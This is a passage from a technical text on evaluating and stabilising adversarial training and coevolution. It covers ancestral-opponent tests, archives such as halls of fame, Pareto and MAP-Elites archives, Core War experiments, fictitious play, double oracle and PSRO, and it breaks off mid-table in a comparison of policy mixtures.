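Cliff and Miller, in *Tracking the red queen*, proposed testing current individuals against ancestral opponents, a method usually shortened to CIAO. The experimenter saves the best individual from each side in every round, plays each one against all the saved opponents from earlier rounds, and puts the results in a grid. The alternating run from the previous section, in which the policy went from P1 to P2 to P3 and back, gives these losses:

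| Policy | a1 (round 1) | a2 (round 2) | a3 (round 3) | a1 (round 4) | a2 (round 5) | a3 (round 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (round 1) | 0 | | | | | |
| P2 (round 2) | 0.7 | 0 | | | | |
| P3 (round 3) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | | | |
| P1 (round 4) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | | |
| P2 (round 5) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | |
| P3 (round 6) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The training loop uses only the results on the main diagonal, which are all zero and look perfect. The rest of the grid shows that the round-3 policy has lost its defence against a1, and that losses repeat every three rounds in diagonal bands. If the policy had switched to R in round 6, its row would be 0.3 throughout, and the switch would look like a setback because the diagonal entry would be 0.3 instead of zero.

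In such a grid, steady progress appears as a smooth gradient and stagnation as a uniform shade. Real grids are less clear, and Cartlidge found them ambiguous enough to recommend using other displays alongside them. Ancestral tests also cover only opponents from the same run, so a policy can beat all of them and still lose to an opponent from another run.

Nolfi and Floreano's *master tournament*, the test behind the flat ten-run average in the previous section, adds the best opponents of later generations. In a true arms race, predators would catch the prey of earlier generations, and prey would escape earlier predators. Nolfi and Floreano found no significant difference between contests against earlier opponents and contests against later ones, even in their best run. Both sides improved for periods and then suddenly got worse, but at different times in different runs, so these changes cancelled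 out in the average. The tournament can also identify the best robot of the whole run, which may not be the last one.

Average scores can hide the worst case. A policy with no loss under nine attacks and a loss of 1 under the tenth averages 0.1, which is better than R's 0.3, so an engineer should record each row's maximum loss as well as its average. Averaging each generation's results also makes cycles harder to see, according to Bader-Natal and Pollack.

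Bader-Natal and Pollack also object to saving only the best of each generation, because "best" has several reasonable definitions and the best individuals reveal little about the population as a whole. They instead test every member of one population against every member of the other, across all generations. With 100 generations and 100 individuals on each side, this takes 100 million contests, compared with 30,000 for the simple version. Keeping only every tenth generation reduces it to a million. Their progress measure then compares the newest population with the oldest one in memory, so the result can depend heavily on how far back the memory reaches. If a cycle returns to its start at the end of that period, the two populations look alike and the comparison doesn't detect the movement between them.

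### Counting cycles, and what a rating hides

Experimenters can also look for intransitivity directly. They play every agent against every other and count the groups of three that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. With n agents and no draws, there is no need to inspect each group, because a group without a cycle always has exactly one agent that beats the other two. If agent i has wᵢ wins, then

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum over i of wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

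Five agents form ten groups of three. If their wins are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the sum is also ten and there are no cycles. If each has two wins, the sum is five, so half the groups are cyclic.

A count of cycles needs a baseline, because chance also produces them. If three equally good agents each play one another once, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. The count also covers only the agents in the set, and training may never go round the cycles that exist among them. When the two sides have different roles, a policy can't play another policy, so the shortest possible cycle has four links, like the ring of predator and prey strategies. Experiments with competing programs in the game Core War, covered in the discussion of archives, use a cycle count to compare training methods.

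A single rating per agent, such as an Elo score, can't capture cycles among agents, because it ranks them from weakest to strongest. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, which wrongly predicts that any two of them are evenly matched.

Ratings can rise even when the agents are not improving. Suppose each new agent plays only the previous one and wins 76 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 200 Elo points. If the agents go round a cycle of three, the fourth is a copy of the first but is rated 600 points higher. Matches between agents from distant rounds would reveal the error.

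### Opponents from outside the run

Held-out opponents avoid some of these problems because they stay the same while the policy changes. Cartlidge cites a backgammon experiment that tested evolved players against PUBEVAL, a fixed program written by another researcher. A rising score against a fixed opponent is a real gain against that opponent. But the test becomes uninformative once every policy wins, and designing a good set of opponents may be as hard as the original problem. In the three-attack table, a set with only a1 and a2 would miss P2's loss of 1 under a3. If the engineer repeatedly uses the set to choose between policies, it is effectively no longer held out.

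The closest practical estimate of the worst-case loss comes from a fresh adversary. The engineer freezes the policy, trains a new adversary against it from scratch, and records the largest loss this adversary finds. Unlike a held-out set, the new adversary can adapt to the policy's present weaknesses, and unlike the adversary from the training run it has not specialised on earlier versions. The result is a lower bound:

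largest loss found ≤ W(θ)

How close the measured worst case comes to the true one depends on the search. If one adversary training run has a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw, ten independent runs will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. Comparisons between policies therefore need the same number of runs and the same computing budget for each policy. The engineer should report the maximum over runs, because an average would dilute a rare success.

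A fresh adversary can also disengage. If all its early attacks fail completely, it has no signal to improve on, and its failure may be mistaken for robustness in the policy. Rewarding the drone's adversary for every centimetre of drift, instead of only for crossing the one-metre limit, helps prevent this. Later sections cover the use of newly trained adversaries against strong Go programs and the GPT-Red work on language models, which includes tests across saved checkpoints.

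### The case for perpetual oscillation

Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, does not regard continuing oscillation as a failure, arguing that it keeps old skills in use. The defenders have to maintain a broad repertoire because the attacker can exploit the gap left by any tactic they drop.

Hill's experiment is a game on a grid with ten lanes. Four defenders try to survive while an attacker creates units that advance on them. The attacker learned to threaten both edges at once ("flanking") and to put a sturdy unit in front of a damaging one ("tandem"). The defenders learned to spread out across the lanes and to converge on a single lane. Hill describes a cycle in which flanking leads to spreading, spreading leads to tandem attacks, and tandem attacks lead to convergence.

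After 500 training games, averaged over 100 runs, flanking appeared in 94.0 per cent of games and tandem attacks in 98.2 per cent, compared with 13.7 and 21.2 per cent for attackers trained against random defenders. Trained games lasted longer than random ones, which gave more opportunity for any tactic, but flanking was still about nine times as frequent per time step as in random play. The experiment is good evidence that training against a learning opponent produces tactics that training against a random one does not.

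It is much weaker evidence for oscillation. The experiment used opponents that acted at random for comparison, with no competent fixed opponent and no stable mixture of opponents. Hill's oscillating performance curve illustrates the typical pattern and is not data from a run. The reported frequencies don't look like a cycle either. If 94.0 per cent of games contain flanking and 98.2 per cent contain tandem attacks, at least 92.2 per cent contain both, so by the end the attacker was combining the two tactics rather than alternating between them.

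Hill also did not test later defenders against earlier attackers, which would have shown directly whether they had kept their skills. Survival times can't replace this test because the two groups of defenders faced different opponents. One group lasted 216 steps against the random attacker it trained with, and the other lasted 83 against an attacker that learned alongside it.

The argument could still hold, but only if old threats return before the policy forgets its answers and the policy has enough capacity to hold several answers at once. If an unused skill lost 5 per cent of its remaining strength per round, 86 per cent would remain after three rounds but only 36 per cent after twenty. In Nolfi and Floreano's experiment, the prey's controller had only 22 adjustable numbers. Old threats returned after about twenty generations, but the prey had to evolve the answers again.

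## Keeping past opponents in an archive

A training loop can keep a policy from forgetting old threats, as the prey robots did, by storing past opponents or attacks in an *archive* and testing new candidates against them as well. The drone engineer, for example, would save every gust her optimiser found and score each new controller against all of them. How well this works depends on what the archive keeps and how she combines the results into one score.

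### The hall of fame

One of the oldest and simplest archives is the *hall of fame*, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew described in 1997 together with two other techniques, shared sampling and competitive fitness sharing. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, combined all three. One generation runs as follows:

1. Choose a small, varied set of current opponents. Take the one that won most often in the last generation, then the one that did best where the first did badly, and so on (shared sampling).
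2. Add a few opponents drawn at random from the hall of fame.
3. Play every candidate against the combined set, compute its fitness, and breed the next generation from the fittest.
4. Add the opponent with the most wins in this generation to the hall of fame, and never remove it.

Rosin also tried shared sampling on the hall of fame itself, but found that random draws worked just as well.

Competitive fitness sharing is a form of the resource sharing described earlier. If Dᵢ is the set of opponents that candidate i beats, and Nⱼ is the number of times opponent j lost, the fitness of i is

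fᵢ = sum over j in Dᵢ of 1/Nⱼ

Suppose 20 policies each face the same four attacks. Nineteen of them withstand the first three attacks and fail the fourth, while the last policy withstands only the fourth. Each of the nineteen scores 3/19, or about 0.16, and the last one scores 1. A plain count of wins would have eliminated the only policy that withstands the fourth attack. Its advantage shrinks as more policies like it appear, and once there are five, each scores 1/5, the same as each of the other fifteen (3/15). The formula therefore keeps both skills in the population, where breeding may combine them, but it does not guarantee that any single policy has both.

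Rosin and Belew tested the techniques on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. In a 1995 paper, they had used two new methods to improve play in several games, including Go, according to Rosin's list of publications. Lubberts and Miikkulainen measured what each technique contributed on small Go boards. They counted the generations a neural network needed to beat gnugo, a public Go program, then repeated the experiment with each technique switched off in turn.

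| Version | Average generations to beat gnugo |
|---|---|
| All three techniques | 7 |
| No hall of fame | 12 |
| No shared sampling | 20 |
| No fitness sharing | 29 |

The hall of fame mattered least by this measure, but the measure is how quickly networks reach a fixed standard, whereas a hall of fame is meant to preserve old skills. The standard was also low, since gnugo was apparently not designed for such small boards, and people could still beat the networks fairly easily. A second comparison is more favourable to coevolution in general. Networks that trained only against gnugo took 18 generations to beat it and then stopped improving, while the coevolved networks in a typical run took five and kept improving.

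### How the score can undo the archive

Training can return to a specialist policy even when the archive contains useful attacks. In the earlier table of four policies and three attacks, alternating best responses never selected R, the robust policy. Suppose the loop now stores every attack and selects the policy with the lowest average loss over the archive.

| Policy | Archive: a1, a2 | Archive: a1, a2, a2 | Archive: a1, a2, a2, a3 | Worst-case loss |
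|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 1 |
| P2 | 0.35 | 0.233 | 0.425 | 1 |
| P3 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Training starts from a1 and selects P1, and the adversary responds with a2. With both attacks in the archive, R has the lowest average loss, which is enough to break the cycle. But R's loss is 0.3 on all three attacks, so the adversary may well propose a2 again. If the archive stores a2 a second time, P2's average falls to 0.233, below R's 0.3, and training returns to a specialist with a worst-case loss of 1. The adversary then finds a3, and once that is stored, R has the lowest average again.

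More generally, if a2 makes up a share p of the archive and a1 the rest, P2's average is 0.7(1 − p), which is lower than R's once p exceeds 4/7. A real hall of fame can easily become this unbalanced. Miconi and Channon point out in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* that champions from neighbouring generations tend to be similar when evolution stabilises.

Removing exact duplicates helps only a little, because slight variants of a2 would have the same effect. Scoring each policy by its largest loss on any stored attack is more reliable. P2 then scores 0.7 and R scores 0.3, however many copies of a2 there are. Later sections cover a stricter version that requires success on every stored case, and another approach that computes equilibrium weights for the archive. Neither accounts for attacks missing from the archive.

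*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge et al., 2026) keeps the average but changes the weights. Its system, FAMOU, uses a language model to rewrite programs that play three-a-side capture the flag with boats. Each new champion joins the pool of opponents, and the system doubles the weight of whichever opponent the champion beats least often. In the example, P2's worst stored attack is a1. Doubling a1's weight from 1/3 to 2/3 raises P2's average to 0.467, and R again has the lowest average.

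Over three runs, FAMOU's programs won 61.7 per cent of games against five opponents kept out of training. The better of two rival systems that trained against fixed opponents won 34.2 per cent with the same language model. Against the five opponents used in training, the rival won 78.0 per cent and FAMOU about 74, so the rival's programs had overfitted to those opponents. It is uncertain how much of FAMOU's advantage on the unseen opponents came from the archive, because FAMOU also changed the weights and played more games to confirm its champions, and Li and colleagues gave the systems equal numbers of iterations but not equal computing time. Each of their tests with one mechanism removed used a single run.

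### Archives that choose what to keep

A *Pareto archive* treats each test as a separate objective instead of averaging the results. A policy *dominates* another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more, so storing a test twice makes no difference. In the compare-on-one game from the previous section, the policy (70, 5) passes the test (50, 10), and the policy (30, 30) fails it. If this is the only stored test, (70, 5) dominates and the archive drops (30, 30). If the archive also holds the test (0, 6), which only (30, 30) passes, neither policy dominates and both stay. A policy of (70, 30) would pass both tests and replace both policies.

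Edwin de Jong's IPCA, the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (2004), applies this idea to both sides. As Jaśkowski and Krawiec describe it in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, the archive accepts a new policy only if no stored policy dominates it. If the new policy needs a new test to show that it isn't dominated, the archive accepts that test too. It then removes any policies that the new one dominates, but never removes a test.

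IPCA guarantees monotonic progress towards the Pareto-optimal set, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. The guarantee applies to what the archive keeps, so it doesn't help if the search never generates the attack that matters. It also assumes that each contest has a fixed result. In a noisy game, one lucky win could make a policy look undominated and permanently add a misleading test to the archive.

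The drawback of the guarantee is that the test archive can grow without limit. The set of policies can also become large. With ten pass-or-fail tests, up to 252 policies can coexist without any dominating another, if each passes a different set of five tests.

A Pareto archive also doesn't determine which policy to deploy. If the raw losses in the earlier table are the objectives, none of the four policies dominates another, because each specialist has zero loss under one attack. The archive keeps R but doesn't rank it above the specialists. If the engineer instead counts any loss up to 0.5 as a pass, R passes all three tests and dominates the specialists, which pass one each.

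De Jong's MaxSolve (2005) aims instead to maximise expected utility, the probability that a policy passes a randomly chosen test. Because this is an average, a policy can score well and still fail in the worst case. MaxSolve guarantees monotonic progress by this measure, again for contests with fixed results. The count of passed tests is reliable only if the archive keeps the tests that policies have passed, so this archive too can keep growing as training finds new ones.

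Later archives were designed to limit this growth. LAPCA keeps policies in a fixed number of layers. The first layer holds policies that no other policy dominates, the second holds those that only members of the first dominate, and so on. LAPCA keeps only the tests that distinguish policies in the same or neighbouring layers. Jaśkowski and Krawiec go further with COSA, which groups tests that measure the same skill at different levels of difficulty. They illustrate this with a small version of Nim, where nine distinct tests reduce to two skills. COSA is designed to keep one test per skill, plus a few needed to tell the stored policies apart.

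Jaśkowski and Krawiec compared COSA, IPCA and LAPCA on compare-on-one with two, three and five numbers per player, giving each method a million contests and averaging the results over ten runs. In the five-number version, COSA completed about 706 generations, IPCA 345, and LAPCA with ten layers 41, because testing against larger archives used more of the budget. Only COSA made substantial progress on a policy's lowest number, which corresponds to its worst case in this game. But the game is designed to have clearly separate skills, which suits COSA, and Jaśkowski and Krawiec leave open whether real problems resemble it. Their results also contradict earlier work in which LAPCA did better than IPCA, possibly because the earlier experiments also created new players by combining old ones.

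### Archives sorted by behaviour

*Quality-diversity* archives sort candidates by what they do. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and stores the best candidate found so far for each cell. It repeatedly copies a stored candidate, alters the copy, tests it, and stores it if the cell for its behaviour is empty or holds a worse candidate. A mediocre candidate with unusual behaviour survives because it competes only within its own cell, and it may later lead to a strong one.

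Most uses of such archives in contests improve only one side. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) evolves the two sides of a battle game in turn. In each generation, one side evolves against 100 opponents, with an archive of up to 25 behaviours for each opponent. The method then sorts all the stored candidates into 100 groups by behaviour and uses the best from each group as opponents for the other side. This takes 100,000 evaluations per generation, or two million over a run of 20 generations.

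These opponents are varied, but they all come from the previous generation, so the archive provides no long-term memory. In the P/R example, the archive would supply a1, a2 and a3 together if the chosen description of behaviour distinguished them, but would keep only one if all three fell into the same cell. Anne and colleagues sometimes saw an arms race, and found that starting each generation from scratch produced more new strategies than carrying over earlier results.

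### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, January 2026) reports the most direct recent test of how much history to keep. The experiment evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash one another. The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells. Warriors take turns executing one instruction each, and one can kill another by placing an invalid instruction where it will execute next. Known strategies include scattering such instructions through the memory, self-copying, and scanning for the enemy.

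Each run starts with one program, called a warrior. In every round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposes changes to existing warriors, and MAP-Elites keeps the best of each type, where type is defined by how much memory a warrior uses and how many parallel processes it starts. Candidates fight in one shared battle with the stored opponents. At each time step the survivors divide a fixed reward equally, so a warrior gains both by surviving and by eliminating others. The winner of the round joins the archive and stays unchanged. The method is deliberately simple, and Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* page presents it as a way to study continual coevolution rather than as a new algorithm.

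As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors separately against each of 294 fixed human-written programs. Together these specialists beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human programs, but a single specialist did so against only 27.9 per cent on average.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the multi-round version from 96 starting programs and varied the history length K. New warriors fought only the latest champion when K = 1, and the last ten champions when K = 10, which the researchers call the full version. To measure generality, they tested each warrior one-on-one against 317 human-written programs not used in training, and calculated the share it beat or tied.

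Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of three-way cycles among champions by 77 per cent across all runs. This is good evidence that the archive works as intended, but avoiding cycles is also close to what the training rewards, since there could be no cycles if every new champion beat all its predecessors one-on-one. Some of the remaining cycles may occur because training uses a shared battle while cycles are defined by duels, and a warrior can do well in a shared battle but lose a duel to one of the other participants.

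Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length, including K = 1, so a long list of opponents wasn't necessary for improvement against unfamiliar programs. But even the K = 1 runs had a kind of memory, because each round's search began with all the earlier champions as material to modify. The experiment varied only how many old champions served as opponents, so it doesn't show what a loop with no memory would do.

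Behaviour also became more similar across runs that started from different warriors, although the code did not. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards one general-purpose way of playing. The effect was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs. Full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds, according to their fitted curves. The search within each round did much worse when they replaced MAP-Elites with a single-cell version, so the results also depend on the behavioural archive.

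None of these measures guarantees worst-case performance. The cycle count covers only champions from the runs, and generality is an average over human programs. One evolved warrior that Kumar and colleagues present as a strong example beats or ties with 84.54 per cent of the 317 human programs, so an adversary could beat it with any of the other 49.

### When a population keeps an equilibrium by itself

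An archive would be less necessary if a population reliably kept a good solution after finding it. In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Benford and Lehre (2025) worked out when this happens in algorithms without an archive. They consider a *strict Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where either side would do worse by changing its choice alone. The original P/R table has no strict Nash equilibrium because all three attacks do equally well against R. When attack a4 from the earlier example is added, R and a4 form one.

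Benford and Lehre call an algorithm γ-stable if, once a share γ of all the policy–attack pairs in the two populations is at the equilibrium, the share is overwhelmingly likely to stay above γ for a time that grows exponentially with the population size. If the probability that mutation leaves a chosen pair unchanged is smaller than γ, no selection rule can make the algorithm γ-stable on the large problems they analyse. Even if selection chose only equilibrium pairs as parents, mutation would leave too few of the offspring at the equilibrium.

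For a particular algorithm that compares two pairs at a time, they prove stability when there is a single strict equilibrium and q is greater than

q₀(γ) = 1/(3√γ − 2γ)²

With γ = 0.5, this is about 0.795. If both sides mutate at the same rate, fewer than 11 per cent of the offspring on each side must differ from their parents. When γ is 0.25 or lower, the formula gives 1 or more, so no mutation rate satisfies the condition. The condition is less strict when one side's gain is the other's loss, but even then the general guarantees don't cover a single newly discovered copy. A population can therefore find the equilibrium and lose it before it spreads.

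In experiments on three games with populations of 10,000, the boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium fell between the proven limits. An archive avoids the mutation limit by storing exact copies, but the problem of recognising which copy to use remains. Benford and Lehre note that identifying the best strategy so far takes a lot of computation and is subjective when there is no fixed measure of quality. The theory also assumes that the equilibrium is a single pair of choices, so it doesn't cover games like the table without R, where the only equilibrium is a mixture.

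### The cost of old opponents

If 100 policies play every stored opponent in each of 1,000 rounds, and each round adds one opponent, training takes about 50 million contests. Sampling ten stored opponents per round reduces this to about a million, but makes rare threats easy to miss. If only one of 500 stored opponents exposes a weakness, a sample of ten has a 2 per cent chance of including that opponent, and twenty rounds of sampling have only about a one-in-three chance of including it at least once.

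Scores from only a few games can be too noisy to use. In Li and colleagues' preliminary tests, scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. Core War results are also noisy, because they depend on where the programs start in memory. Kumar and colleagues averaged each matchup over 20 random placements, so testing one warrior against all 317 human-written programs takes 6,340 simulations of up to 80,000 steps each. They also predicted generality from the source code alone and explained 46 per cent of the variation, which might be enough to discard weak candidates early but not to replace the tests.

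Old opponents also change what the policy learns. After 100 rounds, the latest opponent counts for only 1 per cent of an average over the full archive, so most of the score depends on threats that may no longer matter. Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" and cite robot experiments by Nolfi and Floreano. In the more complex of these, robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at defeating their own ancestors but did worse against robots evolved without one. Miconi and Channon conclude that an archive can produce historical progress, meaning improvement against past opponents, without global progress, meaning improvement against all possible opponents. Lowering the worst-case loss requires global progress.

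Their own algorithm removes an individual after a set number of defeats instead of keeping a separate archive. Successful individuals therefore remain as opponents for a long time, and outdated ones disappear. But once the last opponent using an old attack is gone, nothing stops the policies from losing their ability to withstand it.

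## Training against a weighted mixture of opponents

When an archive scores policies by their average result, extra copies of one attack give it extra weight and can bring training back to a specialist. The engineer can instead set the weights by solving a small game in which the stored policies and attacks are the options, then train each new candidate against the opponent's weighted mixture in the solution. Duplicates then do no harm, because two copies of a2 share the weight that one copy would have had.

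### Why a mixture can be stable

Take only P1, P2, a1 and a2 from the earlier table.

| Policy | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 1 |
| P2 | 0.7 | 0 |

No pair of single choices is stable, because one side always gains by switching. If the policy plays P1 with probability p and P2 otherwise, its expected loss is 0.7(1 − p) under a1 and p under a2. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at p = 0.7/1.7, or about 0.412. The expected loss is then about 0.412 whichever attack the adversary picks. By the same reasoning, the adversary should pick a1 with probability 1/1.7, or about 0.588, which makes the policy's expected loss about 0.412 whether it plays P1 or P2. With these mixtures, neither side can gain by changing only its own.

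Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to any finite number of options, as long as one side's gain is the other's loss. If L(p, q) is the expected loss when the policy side uses mixture p and the adversary uses mixture q, then

min over p of max over q of L(p, q) = max over q of min over p of L(p, q)

The common number is the *value* of the game, and a pair of mixtures that attains it is a Nash equilibrium. It no longer matters which side commits first, as long as that side reveals only its probabilities and not which option it has drawn.

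A computer can find the policy's mixture with a linear program, which looks for probabilities pᵢ and the smallest number v such that

sum over i of pᵢ L(i, j) ≤ v for every attack j

The adversary's problem is the dual of this program. A linear program and its dual have the same optimal value, which proves the theorem.

The equilibrium is only weakly stable. P1 and P2 do equally well against the adversary's mixture, so a policy that drifts from 41 to 50 per cent P1 loses nothing until the adversary reacts. Because nothing pushes the policy back before then, ordinary learning rules tend to circle the equilibrium.

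### Responding to the opponent's whole history

George Brown proposed *fictitious play* in 1949 as a way to compute an equilibrium, and published it in 1951. In each round, each side plays a best response to a mixture of the opponent's past choices, weighted by how often the opponent has made each one.

Suppose both sides start with P1 and a1 in the small game, move at the same time, and break ties in favour of the lower number. The policy plays P1 for 2 rounds, P2 for 8, P1 for 8, P2 for 19, P1 for 16 and P2 for 28, then P1 again through round 100. A mixture that matches these totals, 45% P1 and 55% P2, has an expected loss of at most 0.45, close to the ideal 0.412. But the policy in round 100 is P1 alone, which has a worst-case loss of 1, so an engineer who runs fictitious play and deploys the latest policy gets a specialist.

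In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that under fictitious play, the players' time-averaged payoffs converge to the value of the game in every two-player zero-sum game. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* contrasts this with Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example, a non-zero-sum, three-by-three variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. Play in Shapley's game cycles, and each run of the same choice is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so even the average keeps moving. In the small game above, the runs also lengthen, but they shrink as a share of the history.

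According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the counterexample foreshadowed later findings that equilibria are much easier to compute in zero-sum games than in others. Adversarial training is not always zero-sum. Reduced virulence, for example, rewards an attack for failing some of the time, so Robinson's theorem doesn't cover a training loop that uses it.

Convergence can also be very slow. Robinson's proof implies that with m policies and n attacks, the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten of each, halving this bound takes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of t^(−1/2), which would take only four times as many rounds to halve the error. Simulations long seemed to support this.

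*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted one version of the conjecture with games that have n options per side and in which the error shrinks only as t^(−1/n). The construction assumes that every tie is broken in the most harmful way. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proved Karlin's rate for games whose only non-zero payoffs lie on the diagonal, provided that ties are broken in a fixed order. The small game belongs to this class once a1 and a2 are swapped.

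Wang then showed in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) that convergence can be slow however ties are broken. In a ten-by-ten game with no ties after the first step, the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero.

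### Making the latest policy converge

A different update rule can stop the latest policy from circling, so that there is no need to average. In the earlier game f(x, y) = xy, plain simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards. *Optimistic* gradient descent assumes that the gradient will change in the next step by as much as it changed in the last one:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(2yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(2xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

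With η = 0.1, a hundred of these steps shrink the distance from the solution to about 0.6 of its starting value.

*Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) gives a convergence rate for a generalisation in which the players choose quantum states instead of probabilities. Optimistic steps come within ε of an equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to log(1/ε), so each further decimal place takes about the same number of iterations. The constant of proportionality depends on the size of the game, which may partly explain why Shi and colleagues saw almost no progress with 100 or 1,000 strategies. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) also gives a convergence result for the latest choices of an adaptive version. These results concern games in which the expected loss is linear in each side's choice, but a neural network's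 loss is not linear in its parameters.

### The double oracle algorithm

Fictitious play weights old opponents by how often they appeared. The *double oracle* algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, computes the weights afresh in every round:

1. Store one policy and one attack.
2. Solve the restricted game between the stored policies and the stored attacks. This gives a mixture p of policies and a mixture q of attacks.
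3. Search all policies for the best response to q, and all attacks for the best response to p. These two searches are the oracles.
4. If the new attack inflicts no more loss on p than the new policy suffers under q, stop and return p.
5. Otherwise store both and go back to step 2.

The algorithm runs as follows on the full table, starting from P1 and a1. Each loss in brackets is the result of playing a best response against the opponent's mixture.

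| Round | Stored policies | Stored attacks | Value of restricted game | Policy's best response | Adversary's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 | a1 | 0 | P1 (0) | a2 (1) |
| 2 | P1 | a1, a2 | 1 | P2 (0) | a2 (1) |
| 3 | P1, P2 | a1, a2 | 0.412 | R (0.3) | a3 (0.876) |
| 4 | P1, P2, R | a1, a2, a3 | 0.3 | R (0.3) | any attack (0.3) |

In round 3, the policy finds R, which alternating best responses never reach because it is not the best response to any single attack. R is the best response to a mixture of a1 and a2, against which P1 and P2 both lose 0.412. In the same round, the adversary finds a3, which inflicts a loss of 0.7 on P1 and 1 on P2. Once R and a3 are added, the policy's mixture puts all its weight on R, and the value falls to 0.3.

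The losses in brackets also give lower and upper bounds on the value of the full game. In round 3, the value is at least 0.3, because every policy loses at least that much against the adversary's mixture, and at most 0.876, because no attack can inflict a greater loss on the policy's mixture. The algorithm stops when the two bounds meet. The value of the restricted game is neither a lower nor an upper bound, and here it moves from 0 to 1 to 0.412 to 0.3.

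The table doesn't show a choice the solver makes in round 4. Since R loses 0.3 under every attack, the adversary has several equilibrium mixtures. If the solver keeps the earlier mixture of a1 and a2, R is the best response and the algorithm stops. If the solver puts all the weight on a3, P3 loses nothing, so the algorithm adds P3 and needs one more round before it returns R.

The algorithm must stop in a finite game because every failed test adds at least one new policy or attack. If both best responses were already in the store, neither side could improve on its mixture anywhere in the full game, and the test would succeed. *CAP-DO* (2026) gives an explicit limit, which is the number of policies and attacks missing from the store at the start. Here three policies and two attacks are missing, so the algorithm can make at most five additions. The run in the table makes four.

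### When a search has to stand in for the oracle

Searching every neural network for an exact best response is infeasible, so *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains an approximate one by reinforcement learning. PSRO estimates the restricted game by playing every stored policy against every stored opponent, and lets the engineer choose how to compute the mixture. A related method, online double oracle, avoids solving the restricted game exactly. As *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) describes it, each side gradually shifts probability towards the stored options that have done well and adds best responses to the opponent's current average.

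According to *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), PSRO with equilibrium weights still reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds if the best responses are exact. Approximate best responses weaken both this result and the stopping test. If the policy search always comes within ε₁ of the best response and the attack search within ε₂, the lower bound on the value falls by ε₁ and the upper bound rises by ε₂, so the engineer can still bound her distance from equilibrium. But in reinforcement learning these errors are rarely known. If the two searches in round 3 missed R and a3 and returned only stored options, the measured gap would be zero and the algorithm would stop. It would report a worst-case loss of 0.412 for its mixture of P1 and P2, although a3 could inflict a loss of 0.876. Training a fresh adversary against the final mixture is therefore as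 necessary as training one against a single policy.

Ficici and Pollack had already brought equilibrium weights to coevolution in 2003 with their *Nash memory*, an archive in two parts. One part holds the strategies that have positive weight in the current equilibrium mixture, and the other is a reserve of limited size. When evolution finds a candidate that beats the mixture, the program solves the game again over both parts and the new strategy. Strategies that lose their weight move to the reserve, because they may regain it after the next discovery, but when the reserve is full the program discards some of them. The search only has to find a strategy that beats the mixture, whereas an oracle has to find the best response, so Nash memory is better suited to evolution.

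Some systems keep the old opponents but skip the calculation, and Kumar and colleagues contrast their Core War method with PSRO on this point.

### Two experiments with generated programs

In 2026, two groups applied these ideas to programs written by language models, and both compared the result with training against only the latest opponent.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write both policies and the environments that test them, in maze-solving, two-dimensional navigation and simulated city driving. In each round, the model writes several variants of an existing policy, and the system keeps the one that does best in the newest environment. The system then runs every stored policy in every stored environment, averages 100 episodes per pair, and solves a linear program for the mixture of policies with the best worst-case score. The model then writes several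 new environments, and the system keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

Sygkounas and colleagues compared the equilibrium mixture with the latest policy alone and with an equal mixture of all policies so far. The scores below come from standard environments not used in training, and the best possible score is 1.

| Test environment | Latest policy | Equal mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
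|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Large maze with a key and a door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in an unseen town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

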